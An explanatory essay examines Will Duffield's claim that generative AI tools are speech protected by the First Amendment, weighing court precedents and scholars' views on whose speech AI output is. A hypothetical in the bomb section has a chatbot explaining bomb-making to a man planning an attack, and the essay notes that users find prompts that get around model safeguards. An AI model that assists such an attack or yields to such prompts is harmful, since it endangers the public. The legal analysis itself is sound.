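# Will Duffield's case that generative AI output is speech protected by the First Amendment

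## Duffield's work and the free-speech law behind his argument

Will Duffield, who studies speech and internet governance at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that text and image generators are tools of expression like the pen and the printing press. He concludes that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects them, so the government cannot legally take them away from people.

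Duffield's argument concerns generative AI, which is software trained on large collections of data to produce new text, images, audio or video in response to a user's request. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, is the best-known example. Others include Stable Diffusion and DALL·E, which turn typed descriptions into pictures. The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press", and American courts have developed a large body of rules for applying it. If Duffield is right that the amendment covers these programs, those rules determine how far legislatures may regulate them.

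### Career and statements on AI

Duffield trained in political theory rather than law. He has a bachelor's degree from Sarah Lawrence College and a master's from the London School of Economics, and he worked at the Cato Institute as a research assistant before becoming a policy analyst there. An older biography, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Will Duffield*, still lists him as a policy analyst, the position he held when he spoke about AI. By September 2025, his Cato profile page, also titled *Will Duffield*, listed him as an adjunct scholar.

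Most of Duffield's work concerns social media, particularly "jawboning", which *Jawboning against Speech* (Duffield, 2022) defines as "the use of official speech to inappropriately compel private action". In his main example, from 2021, President Biden accused Facebook of "killing people" by hosting posts that questioned coronavirus vaccines. Biden's press secretary pressed the company to remove such posts faster and said that about a dozen people were the source of most of them. The White House communications director then said that the administration was reviewing Section 230, the statute that protects platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. Congress could not have outlawed the posts, but Facebook could delete them and had reason to fear losing that protection. Duffield thought the vaccine claims "almost certainly false" but held that the Constitution protected them. His position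 matters for AI because much of the worry about AI concerns convincing falsehoods.

Duffield was not optimistic about the courts. Under *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), which concerned a Rhode Island commission that warned book distributors and reminded them of its duty to recommend prosecutions, an official may make requests of an intermediary but violates the First Amendment by threatening it. Because officials can be vague and platforms rarely explain why they remove a post, Duffield put more hope in rules made by Congress and in voters choosing temperate officials. The Supreme Court has since ruled unanimously against jawboning in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). ICLE's *After Murthy v. Missouri, Diffuse Jawboning Remains Murky* recounts that in the same term six justices found that the plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri*, who complained of federal pressure on social media companies, lacked standing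 to sue. Lakier (2026), a law professor at the University of Chicago, still calls the First Amendment law on jawboning contested.

Duffield has said little publicly about AI. His main contribution is a podcast interview released on 7 January 2023, about five weeks after ChatGPT appeared, by Human Progress, a Cato project. His colleague Chelsea Follett interviewed him and said at the end that ChatGPT had supplied the ideas for most of her questions. They discussed office jobs, drug discovery, a robotic arm and the thought experiment of a machine that turns the earth into paperclips. Duffield made the constitutional claim in part of one answer, about how policymakers should regulate AI. He said they should recognise that "these are speech tools", and that taking that expression away from people "would not just be wrong, but illegal". He named no court case. There was also little American regulation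 for him to respond to, though he mentioned a letter in which Representative Anna Eshoo called open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and retrain, unsafe.

Duffield then discussed ChatGPT in a 16-minute episode of Cato's daily podcast on 16 March 2023, which Play Podcasts lists as "Panic at the Chatbot" under *Cato Podcast*. In its two-sentence summary, the Cato Institute reports his view that many of the fears about ChatGPT are unfounded, but does not mention the First Amendment. A month earlier, he had been on the same programme to discuss a Supreme Court case on Section 230 and algorithms, a related topic that concerns how platforms recommend other people's posts.

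Duffield has no known later statement on AI, so his view of the laws of 2025 and 2026 is not on record. Cato's more recent case against AI regulation comes from colleagues, with whom he may well agree. David Inserra has made a large part of that case, first in a briefing paper, *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression* (2024), and then in *NO FAKES, Real Censorship* (2026), which attacks a Senate bill about AI replicas of people's voices and likenesses. A Cato Institute press release, *Cato Expert* (2026), opposed a Minnesota proposal to remove AI from the free-speech protection of the state constitution.

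### How a court would judge a ban on AI images of politicians

Suppose a state makes it a crime to publish an AI-generated image of anyone who holds or seeks public office. A resident uses an image generator to make a picture of the governor asleep under his desk, posts it with a joke about his work habits, and receives a summons. She argues that the law violates the First Amendment.

The resident is right to direct her complaint at the government, because the First Amendment binds federal, state and local government but not private companies. A bookshop may decline to stock a novel, but a city council that orders the shop to remove it has probably acted unconstitutionally. If the company behind the image generator had simply programmed it to refuse politicians' faces, the resident would have no constitutional claim. Duffield accepts this. He told Human Progress that some firms keep their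 models closed and "that's fine if it's their private decision". Jawboning, in which officials pressure a company to restrict speech, is harder to classify. If the governor's office had threatened to investigate the company unless it blocked such pictures, the refusal would look like a private choice but would be government censorship. Testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee describes such coercion as generally unconstitutional. The resident doesn't need to look for a hidden threat, because her case involves a statute and a prosecutor.

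The court would next have to decide whether the First Amendment applies to the activity. Lawyers call this coverage and distinguish it from protection, which concerns whether a given rule on a covered activity is unconstitutional. A newspaper publisher cannot plead freedom of the press against a speeding ticket for a delivery van, because driving is not speech. An editorial that calls the mayor a thief is speech, so the amendment covers it, but the mayor may still win a libel suit. The government can therefore sometimes restrict speech, though a good deal of popular argument about AI assumes otherwise. Duffield's remarks about speech tools bear mainly on coverage, and they support a conclusion about an outright ban on the tools much better than one about narrower rules.

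The First Amendment probably covers the resident's picture, as it would clearly cover a pencil drawing she made of the sleeping governor. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that it covers video games, and Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the basic principles of free speech "do not vary" with the technology. FIRE (2024), a free-speech advocacy group, now applies that line to AI. The state would answer that a machine made the image, and legal scholars disagree about whose speech such output is, if anyone's. The court might not have to resolve that disagreement. Sunstein (2024) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* that although AI is not human, restrictions on it can still raise serious First Amendment issues when they affect human speakers or viewers. This statute affects both, because it punishes the resident for posting a political joke and keeps others from seeing it.

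Once a court decides that the First Amendment covers the expression at issue, it has to choose a test. The law professor Eugene Volokh said on Lawfare's podcast that "pretty much the first question" at this stage is whether the government is restricting speech because of what it communicates or for some unrelated reason. A town's ban on loudspeakers on residential streets after ten at night is content-neutral, since the noise is the same whatever the speaker is shouting, but a ban on loudspeakers criticising the council is content-based. A rule can be content-based even if the government is not hostile to the speech it restricts. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), an Arizona town allowed political signs to be larger and to stay up longer than signs directing people to church services. The Supreme Court did not find that the town disliked churches, but it treated the code as content-based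 because an official had to read a sign to know which limit applied.

A great deal hangs on this classification:

| | Strict scrutiny | Intermediate scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Usual trigger | The rule depends on the subject or message of the speech | The rule burdens speech without regard to what it says |
| Purpose the state must show | Compelling | Important or significant |
| Fit between rule and purpose | The least restrictive means | No substantially greater burden on speech than the purpose needs |
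| Example | A sign code that sorts signs by topic | A limit on the volume of concerts in a park |

Governments usually lose under strict scrutiny, though in *Burson v. Freeman* (1992) the Supreme Court upheld a Tennessee ban on campaigning within 100 feet of a polling place. They often win under intermediate scrutiny. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), for example, the Court let New York City require bands at a Central Park bandshell to use the city's sound equipment and technician.

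The ban on AI images of politicians is content-based on its face, because a police officer has to look at the picture to see who is in it. Banning AI images of everyone would only partly help the legislature. It could then argue that the rule concerns a method of production, like a rule about spray paint. But if the reason for the ban is that viewers will believe the pictures, the harm comes from what the pictures communicate, and the rule is still aimed at content under Volokh's framing. A ban that wide would also cover birthday cards, so it would fit its purpose less well under either test.

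The state can also prevail by showing that the images belong to an unprotected category, one of the narrow kinds of speech that government may punish, such as fraud, defamation, incitement to imminent lawless action, true threats and child sexual abuse material. The First Amendment does not protect a car dealer who winds back an odometer and advertises the low mileage, for example. The Supreme Court has been reluctant to add categories, and in *United States v. Stevens* (2010) it declined to add depictions of animal cruelty. False speech is not an unprotected category by itself. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), a member of a California water board had falsely said that he held the Medal of Honor, and the Court struck down the federal law that made his lie a crime.

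Some AI images of politicians would fit one of the categories. For example, a fabricated photograph of a senator taking a bribe could be defamatory if the publisher knew it was fake. The image of the sleeping governor is more like the gross parody of a well-known preacher in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). The Court sided with the magazine that published it because no reasonable reader would have taken the parody for fact. Because the statute treats the forged bribe and the joke alike, the state cannot defend the entire statute by pointing to the forgeries.

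Under strict scrutiny, a court might well accept that keeping voters from being deceived is a compelling purpose, but the ban is too broad. It covers flattering portraits, obvious jokes and pictures labeled "made with AI", none of which deceives anybody. The state could instead rely on libel suits, punish only knowing deception, or leave the governor to respond with a real photograph. The prosecution would almost certainly fail. To have the entire statute struck down, a challenger would also have to show that its unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its lawful ones. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent two cases about social media laws back to the lower courts because they had not made that comparison. The showing should not be hard here, because jokes and commentary make up so much of what people do with images of politicians.

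Legislators generally draft more carefully than this. In testimony to the Senate Rules Committee, Cohn cited a bill that four senators from both parties introduced in September 2023. It covered only "materially deceptive" AI-generated content in elections. Such a law still restricts speech based on its content, but it is much more closely tailored to the harm it is meant to prevent.

The legislature might instead replace its ban with a rule that everyone who posts an AI image of a politician must label it. This would burden speech less than a ban, but it would still be a burden because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. A state can require jam makers to list their ingredients, but the Supreme Court held in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) that Ohio could not fine a woman for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. Duffield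 noted the general rule against compelled speech in his jawboning paper and wrote that courts have mostly extended it to publishers and other intermediaries. He was writing about officials who demand that platforms carry certain posts, and he did not discuss labels on AI images.

Courts are more lenient about required labels in commercial advertising than in other speech. *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no fee unless you win" to add that a losing client might still owe costs, because the statement was factual, uncontroversial and reasonably related to preventing deception. Outside commerce, courts have often applied strict scrutiny to orders to add words to someone's message, because the added words change its content. The resident was not selling anything, so a state would find it harder to justify a label on her joke about the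 governor than the same label on a car advertisement. It would be harder still if the notice had to be so large that it covered the desk.

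## Duffield's argument, premise by premise

Duffield made his constitutional claim in a few sentences of the 2023 interview, and a few minutes later he defended it by comparing generators with printers and video recorders. Put in order, the argument in the Human Progress transcript has four premises:

1. Text and image generators are speech tools, meaning technologies that people use to express themselves.
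2. Courts have extended First Amendment protection from the pen and the printing press to later expressive technologies.
3. Taking such a tool away from people therefore restricts their expression.
4. When someone misuses the tool, the fault lies with that user, and the law should punish the user rather than the tool or its maker.

Duffield concludes that taking generators away from people would be wrong and illegal. The legal claim rests mainly on the first three premises. The premise about users addresses the worry that some people will do harm with generators. It can also support the legal claim, because strict scrutiny requires the least restrictive means, and a ban on the tool fails that test if prosecuting the wrongdoers would prevent the harm just as well.

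Duffield had policy reasons too. In January 2023 he thought it was too early for much regulation because nobody yet knew how people would use or misuse the tools, and he expected the lessons of that period to apply to later systems. He also feared that rules strict enough to prevent misuse would limit access to powerful and vetted users and move development into government and academia. He pointed to nuclear energy, where he thought military purposes had steered the research, and said that "closed AI is more likely to be military AI".

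The argument from timing weakens as experience accumulates, since the point of waiting was to learn which misuses occur. The strength of the argument about access depends on the misuse. If only a government can fabricate convincing video, its citizens may well be better off having the same tools, but every additional person who can build a bomb adds to the danger. Both arguments are reasons for a legislature to consider, and a court wouldn't strike down a law merely for coming too early.

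### What makes a generator a speech tool

The label suits most of the uses Duffield described. In one, a young man with a lawn-mowing business, who found answering emails harder than mowing lawns, had ChatGPT turn his rough notes into business English. In another, an architect's client could redraw the plans himself instead of explaining what he disliked about them. If a law took these programs away, both men would lose a way to tell other people what they want.

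Similar software also has uses that are hardly speech. Duffield mentioned drug discovery and a Google robotic arm, and he placed programs that write computer code somewhere between these uses and speech. On his account, a system is a speech tool because of what people do with it, and people can use one system for several things. He therefore limited his constitutional claim to generators "to the extent" that they are expressive tools.

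Duffield also said that viewers can ask what a painter meant by distorting a hand, but that an extra finger in a generated picture means nothing. He thought images made from a single prompt would lack this kind of intention until artists had generators built into their ordinary software. If he is right, someone who types six words and accepts the first result has expressed less than someone who drew the picture, which weakens the comparison with a pen.

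Duffield's premise is one of several possible grounds for First Amendment coverage, and its strength varies with how much the user contributes. In FIRE's *Censoring the technologies of free expression*, Ryne Weiss and Ronald Collins count four groups whose rights an image generator involves: the programmers, the user who writes the prompt, anyone who shares the picture, and the audience. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, considers the comparison with a camera or word processor unnecessary because, in his view, courts have never made human authorship a condition of protection.

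### How courts have treated new media

Duffield is right that most media eventually gained First Amendment protection, but he leaves out how long it took and how much the rules still differ between media. In *Mutual Film v. Industrial Commission of Ohio* (1915), the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require a censor's approval before anyone could show a film. The justices called film exhibition "a business, pure and simple" and refused to treat it as part of the press. They were applying the free-speech clause of Ohio's constitution, because the Court had not yet applied the First Amendment to the states, but film remained without constitutional protection for 37 years.

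The Court changed its mind in *Burstyn v. Wilson* (1952), after New York withdrew the licence for Roberto Rossellini's *The Miracle* because it considered the film sacrilegious. Films still had less protection than newspapers. In 1961 the Court upheld a Chicago rule requiring distributors to submit films to the city before showing them, and it did not require film censors to act quickly and go to court to defend a ban until *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965).

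Broadcasters have never had the same freedom as printers. Unlike a newspaper, a radio station needs a federal licence, which may carry duties. In *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court upheld a Federal Communications Commission order that a Pennsylvania station give the journalist Fred Cook free time to reply to an attack it had aired on him. The Court did so because there were fewer frequencies than people who wanted to broadcast. Five years later, in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, it struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a similar right of reply in newspapers.

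In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom that defends full protection for AI output, Barthold (2026) calls the reasoning about scarce frequencies "poppycock". That reasoning is hard to apply to generators, because one company's chatbot doesn't use up a channel that another company needs. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Court declined to extend the broadcasting rules to the internet.

Video games are the best precedent for Duffield. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), California defended a ban on selling violent games to minors partly by arguing that players take part in the violence instead of just watching it. The Court gave games full protection anyway. Lyons draws on that ruling for chatbots, whose replies also depend on what the user does.

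Justice Scalia's line in *Brown* that the basic principles "do not vary" comes from *Burstyn*, where the Court had said one sentence earlier that each method of expression "tends to present its own peculiar problems". The history gives good reason to expect courts to apply the First Amendment to generators, and to do so faster than they did for film, but less reason to expect every rule for the printing press to carry over.

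### From coverage to illegality

A law that takes away a speech tool restricts expression, even if it never mentions a message. Barthold's example is a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that publications used. Because the state exempted the first $100,000 of materials each year, a few large newspapers paid nearly all of the tax. Minnesota said it was taxing supplies, not speech, but the Supreme Court struck down the tax in *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983).

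The justices objected that Minnesota had singled out the press. They found no sign of a censorial motive apart from the structure of the tax, although Barthold describes it as plainly aimed at suppressing expression. They also said that newspapers must pay the general taxes that other businesses pay. An AI company would likewise have a weak case against an ordinary sales tax, and Barthold accepts that states may regulate an AI company's data practices, cybersecurity and energy use.

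So Duffield must also show that a restriction on expression fails the test a court applies to it before he can conclude that the restriction is illegal. The choice of test depends first on whether the rule targets content, and Sunstein further separates rules about a subject from rules about a viewpoint. A law against generated images of any candidate restricts a subject, while a law against generated images that flatter one party restricts a viewpoint, and courts are much more hostile to viewpoint rules.

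Calling generators tools may even lead courts to apply a test that is easier for the government to pass. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, the law professor Peter Salib points out that courts often apply intermediate scrutiny to rules on things that help people speak, such as loudspeakers and television cables. He would put chatbots in the same class when people use them to proofread essays or suggest phrases. He acknowledges that Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson make the same comparison but think such a tool deserves the full protection that the internet has.

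The precedents do not support a single test for every tool. Salib lists paper and ink among his examples, yet the Court required a compelling justification for Minnesota's tax on them. The test depends mostly on what the rule singles out. A court can conclude from Duffield's label that the First Amendment is involved, but not which test to use.

Even removing a popular speech tool can be legal. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a federal law that would shut the video app out of the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. About 170 million Americans used the app. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny, and accepted the government's interest in keeping data on those users from China. Barthold regrets the ruling, which he says "embarrassed the future, and quickly". The ruling also rested on foreign control, so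 it would not help a state that wanted to ban an American image generator. But it does show that the government can't be barred from removing a tool simply because people use it to speak.

Duffield may have skipped this step because of the kind of regulation he expected. He told Human Progress that a government serious about preventing misuse would probably restrict access to the models instead of legally restricting their outputs. If every AI law took the models away from the public, most would face the tests that governments usually lose. His argument has much less force against a law that keeps the models available but forbids one harmful use.

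### Printers, video recorders and the user's responsibility

Duffield argued that fault should rest with the user. He observed that companies may sell printers without making sure that nobody prints government secrets or images of abuse, and that VHS recorders were legal although people could use them to copy tapes illegally. For AI, he gave the example of someone who retrains an open model to make child sexual abuse images. He said that this person has committed a crime and that prosecutors should charge them.

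The Supreme Court did protect the maker of a video recorder, but under copyright law. In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), film studios sued Sony over the Betamax, a rival of VHS, because viewers were using it to record films from television. The Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four because the machine was capable of substantial lawful uses, such as recording a programme to watch later. The ruling interpreted a statute, which Congress can amend. In 1998 Congress passed a law requiring new VHS recorders to include copy-control technology, so the history of VHS includes the kind of mandatory safeguard that Duffield was arguing against.

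Within copyright law, his position is stronger now than when he spoke. In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music* (2026), record companies tried to hold the internet provider Cox liable for its customers' music piracy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Court held that contributory infringement requires intent, which a plaintiff can show only if the company induced the infringement or tailored its service to infringement. Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) says this upended decades of lower-court decisions that had treated knowledge of infringement as enough. Magnani, in *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox*, expects the ruling to have profound implications for generative AI companies. However, those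 companies differ from Cox in an important way, because their own systems produce the pictures or text, while Cox carried files that its customers had chosen.

*Smith v. California* (1959), which Barthold discusses, is a better constitutional precedent for Duffield. Los Angeles had convicted a bookseller for having an obscene book in his shop, without having to prove he knew what was in it. The Court reversed because a bookseller liable for every page would stock only what he had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful books as well. An AI company automatically liable for every output would have a similar reason to make its chatbot refuse lawful requests. But the Court objected to liability without knowledge, and did not hold that only the reader can be at fault.

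The comparison to a printer is also questionable, because a printer's user supplies every word. Duffield himself said that a generator creates a "wholly novel picture or text" in response to a prompt. The man with the lawn-mowing business supplied the message that ChatGPT put into sentences, but someone who asks for a poem about autumn supplies little more than the subject.

This difference matters most when nobody misuses the model. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) report that an early version of ChatGPT falsely said Lemley, a Stanford law professor, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. They suspect that the model associated him with the offence because he had written academic articles about it. Someone who gets that answer to an innocent question about Lemley has done nothing wrong, so a rule that makes the user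 responsible would leave nobody responsible. Duffield's rule suits the man who deliberately retrains a model, but not a false accusation that no person wrote.

### Help with building a bomb

Duffield said that he had real concerns "outside of this speech realm". Most people who become terrorists are not very bright, he said, and an AI assistant might help someone build a bomb they could not have built alone. He was probably changing the subject from propaganda, not stating a legal rule. But a chatbot gives this help as text, just as it writes an email about mowing a lawn, so he needs a way to distinguish the two kinds of text.

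Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he wants to blow up a courthouse. The chatbot explains how to make a bomb and helps him fix problems as he builds it. The police arrest him before he can use it. Prosecuting him raises no serious free-speech problem, because building a bomb is conduct. Duffield's rule of user responsibility works well here if the police arrive in time. The harder questions are whether the company is liable for the chatbot's answers and whether a legislature may forbid them in advance.

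The subject of the answers does not put them outside the First Amendment. Lyons notes that courts have treated recipes and instruction manuals as protected speech, and a chemistry textbook may explain why certain compounds explode. The incitement exception also fits poorly. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), which concerned a Ku Klux Klan leader's speech at a rally, the government may punish advocacy of crime only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Instructions may not urge anyone to act, and a reader may wait months before following them.

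Courts deal with instructions more directly through the rule on speech integral to criminal conduct, which goes back to *Giboney v. Empire Storage* (1949). Henderson and colleagues use Volokh's summary of the rule, under which the speech must help cause or threaten some other illegal act, so the government can't invoke the exception just by declaring the speech itself a crime. A getaway driver who says "turn left here" is speaking, but the First Amendment does not protect his part in the robbery.

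The leading case on published instructions is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). A man killed three people with the help of a book called *Hit Man*, and the victims' relatives sued the publisher. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment would not protect the publisher if it had meant to assist murderers, and found the book's instructions too detailed to count as abstract advocacy. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. Judges have mostly refused to impose liability in less extreme cases.

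Congress has drawn a similar line for explosives. A 1999 law makes it a crime to teach someone to make a bomb if the teacher intends the lesson to serve a federal crime of violence, or knows that the student intends to use it for one. A human tutor who heard the man's plan for the courthouse and kept teaching him would break that law. A chatbot has no intent that a court would recognise, and its developer probably never saw the conversation.

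Henderson and colleagues therefore expect existing law to excuse AI developers in all but the most extreme cases. They cite *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack sued social media companies for aiding it. The companies' knowledge that the group used their services was not enough to make them liable. A developer might be liable if it deliberately trained a model to assist criminals, but that would be rare and hard to prove. On this analysis, current law already comes close to Duffield's rule, mostly because developers lack the state of mind that liability requires. Henderson and colleagues do not regard that as a reason to give AI companies blanket immunity.

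A legislature could respond by forbidding dangerous outputs whatever the developer intended. Salib thinks that if AI output were protected speech, a ban limited to something like instructions for making the nerve agent VX might survive strict scrutiny. But he doubts such a narrow ban would work. Users keep finding prompts that get around a model's safeguards, so he wants the law to also apply, as a buffer, when a model explains how to make tear gas or rat poison. A court applying strict scrutiny could easily find that too broad.

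Salib would avoid the difficulty by denying that the output is protected speech. Where people use it as a tool for speaking, he would apply intermediate scrutiny. He relies on *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), in which the Supreme Court let a city keep adult cinemas away from homes and schools because the city was trying to prevent crime, not suppress films. He argues that a rule on dangerous outputs would likewise aim to prevent mass death rather than suppress an idea. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because the cinemas could still show their films elsewhere in the city, while Salib's rule would forbid the instructions themselves. The danger also comes from what the reader learns, which is why the rule looks content-based.

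A recent case about 3D-printed guns provides another way to draw Duffield's line. Defense Distributed publishes files for 3D-printing a plastic pistol, and New Jersey made it a crime to send such files to residents without a manufacturer's licence. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) wrote that the First Amendment does not cover "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". Her court upheld the dismissal of the challenge because the company had said too little about its files for the judges to classify them. In August 2026, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide when the First Amendment covers code, a question on which they say the federal appeals courts disagree.

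Under Judge Krause's approach, some AI output could fall outside speech. If an AI system writes a program that breaks into a power company's network and runs the program itself, the output may never convey anything to a reader. Bomb instructions in plain English are different, because they work only when somebody reads and understands them. Duffield's boundary between emails and bomb-making therefore has to depend on whether someone knowingly helps with a particular crime and how specific the help is, rather than on the subject or on whether the output is speech.

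The government can sometimes regulate even speech on the protected side of that boundary. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that barred Americans from training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of settling disputes. The Court accepted that this ban restricted speech and applied a demanding test, which the law passed. A narrow rule against detailed help with bombs would also have a fair chance of being upheld.

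Such a rule would still conflict with Duffield's view that the user, not the toolmaker, should be responsible. Yet when he discussed the bomb, he worried about an assistant with no "moral side constraints" and compared it to an intelligent person who doesn't care about harming others, a worry nobody has about a printer. A developer may add such constraints voluntarily without raising a First Amendment problem. Duffield said getting them right was important, but he did not say whether the law could require them.

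## Whether AI output is anyone's speech

Duffield compares a generator to a pen, which writes only what its owner means to say. Whether a generator works the same way depends on how someone uses it. Suppose the resident who made the picture of the sleeping governor generated forty versions, chose one, painted out a stray hand, moved the budget papers under his cheek and wrote the caption. She seems to be speaking through a tool. Her neighbour, who typed "Was the governor's budget any good?" into a chatbot and got six paragraphs back, seems more like someone reading.

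A law violates the First Amendment only if it violates somebody's rights, so a challenger has to say whose. Few scholars think the rights belong to the software. Sunstein compares AI to a toaster or a blanket, neither of which has rights, and both he and Salib cite a 1983 appeals court decision that Blackie the Talking Cat was not a person under the Bill of Rights. The law professors Toni Massaro and Helen Norton argued in 2016 that existing law did not rule out rights for a sufficiently advanced AI, which could add to democratic culture and help people find the truth. Salib answers that Belgians in Belgium already do both but have no First Amendment rights. The rights could instead belong to the user, the company that builds and tunes the model, or the person who reads the output.

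Salib argues that when a chatbot answers a question, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. The AI system has no such rights. Its makers do not communicate through its answers, because they never thought of most of them. Its users do not either, because they usually ask in order to get something they had not thought of. A corporation cannot be the speaker instead, since its speech rights derive from those of the people in it. Salib does not need to deny that the answer is speech in the ordinary sense. A Belgian's lecture in Belgium is also speech, but the lecturer has no First Amendment rights.

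### The user

Sunstein gives the best argument for the user. He says that if someone prompts an AI system for text that criticises the president and the government forbids that text, the government is regulating a person, and AI is "the person's instrument". He gives the example of filmmakers who use AI to produce images for their films, and the resident is in much the same position.

In reply, Salib describes asking GPT-4 for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo. The poem mentioned cream, which the traditional recipe does not contain. He says that if Amber had asked her friend Betty for the poem, nobody would accuse Amber of a mistake about cream. Asking for an "evocative, sensuous" haiku would not make the poem Amber's either. This argument is convincing when applied to the neighbour, who has asserted nothing about the budget, regardless of what is in the six paragraphs.

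The argument is less convincing for the resident, and Salib partly agrees. He distinguishes producing an output from adopting it. A user who reads a slogan, likes it and posts it has made it her own speech. Even on his theory, therefore, a law that punishes the resident for posting her picture restricts her speech. He thinks a law that prevents the generator from making the picture does not, because she cannot adopt a picture that does not exist yet.

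That distinction is hard to maintain over forty versions. By the thirtieth, the resident is correcting a picture she has already chosen, and a rule that blocks the next version stops her before she has finished. Salib would still apply only the intermediate scrutiny he favours for speech tools. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson want full protection for such tools. Their argument in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) relies on both the user's interest in speaking and the interest in receiving what the program produces, so it covers the neighbour as well.

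### The company

Barthold argues that AI companies act as editors when they choose training data, decide what the model should refuse, and tune how it answers. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court described a social media platform's selection and ranking of posts as expressive activity, and Barthold sees no reason to treat a chatbot differently. He notes that when Google's image generator produced Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in early 2024, people blamed Google, which then changed the system. Blame alone does not prove that Google was speaking, since people also blame carmakers for bad brakes, but in this case they objected to what the pictures conveyed.

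Salib objects that a company building a chatbot has no message to convey. The designer of a video game about a border guard in a totalitarian state makes sure its scenes express her view of such states. OpenAI, by contrast, wanted GPT-4 to be able to talk about anything, including the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, on which its engineers presumably had nothing to say. Salib compares tuning a model to raising a child. A mother who can't stand Aunt Jennifer may teach her daughter to be kind, but if the daughter then says that she loves Aunt Jennifer, the mother has not said so.

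Barthold answers with *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), in which the Court protected the organisers of a St Patrick's Day parade who had excluded one group but admitted almost everyone else. The organisers did not need a single theme, so he thinks an AI company does not need one either.

Both sides have a point, because they describe different acts. People at the company decide what a chatbot refuses and how readily it contradicts its users, but they don't decide what it says about rootworms. Even Salib allows that tuning a model might be expressive even if its outputs are not the tuner's speech. A law requiring every chatbot to praise the governor would override the company's decisions about its product, so the company would have a much stronger speech claim in that case than over a single sentence it did not foresee.

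Duffield has little reason to rely on the company's speech rights. If the output is the company's own speech, the company looks more like an author than a printer manufacturer, and it is harder to argue that only the user is responsible. The companies also seem wary of being treated as authors. *Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) notes that Google tells customers not to attribute Gemini's suggestions to Google.

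### The reader

Barthold starts with the neighbour's best claim, that she has a right to read the answer. *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) concerned a federal law that let the Post Office hold back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont wanted his copy of the *Peking Review*, and the Supreme Court struck down the requirement as a limit on "the addressee's First Amendment rights". Barthold gave a simpler example at a September briefing held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026). An American has a right to read Aristotle, he said, even though Aristotle died in Greece more than 2,000 years ago and has no First Amendment rights.

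Salib accepts that readers and listeners have rights but thinks those rights are weak when the speaker has none. He relies on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which American academics had invited Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, to speak, and the Attorney General refused to let him into the country. The Court recognised the academics' First Amendment interest in hearing Mandel, but it ruled for the government because the Attorney General's reason for excluding him was "facially legitimate and bona fide", a much easier standard to meet than strict scrutiny.

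Sunstein thinks the result depended on Congress's special power over immigration. Salib answers with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), another immigration case, in which the Court protected a foreign union organiser who had rights of his own because he was already in the United States. He also cites *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), a non-immigration case in which the Court let California prison officials refuse journalists face-to-face interviews with particular prisoners.

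These cases show that the speaker's status can matter. But *Mandel* and *Pell* arose at the border and in prison, where courts give officials unusual latitude, and someone using a chatbot at home is in neither setting. *Lamont* also involved foreign material, and the reader won. Salib says that case was mainly about forcing dissidents to identify themselves, but this explanation fits poorly with what the Court wrote about the addressee. Barthold leaves *Mandel* off his list of favourable precedents and calls it "a wash". Sunstein favours the reader's right but acknowledges that courts have not settled whether it extends to material from AI.

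### What the government could then restrict

Salib would let the government restrict AI output for any genuine and legitimate reason when only listeners' rights are at stake. Apart from the rules on dangerous instructions, the largest effect would be on falsehoods. Courts protect some of people's false statements because punishing them might deter others from saying true and valuable things. Salib thinks this reason doesn't apply when the speaker has no rights, so the government could fairly easily regulate false chatbot answers if it limited itself to factual claims and left opinions alone.

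Duffield thought false claims about vaccines were protected on Facebook. Under Salib's theory, such a claim would have very little protection when a chatbot produced it and much more once a user posted it. Officials would also have to decide which answers were false, a power American courts have been reluctant to give them.

Salib is more cautious about a law against bigoted outputs. Such a law would single out a viewpoint, and he is unsure whether *Mandel* would allow that outside immigration. He suggests forbidding chatbots to make threats of any kind, including racist ones.

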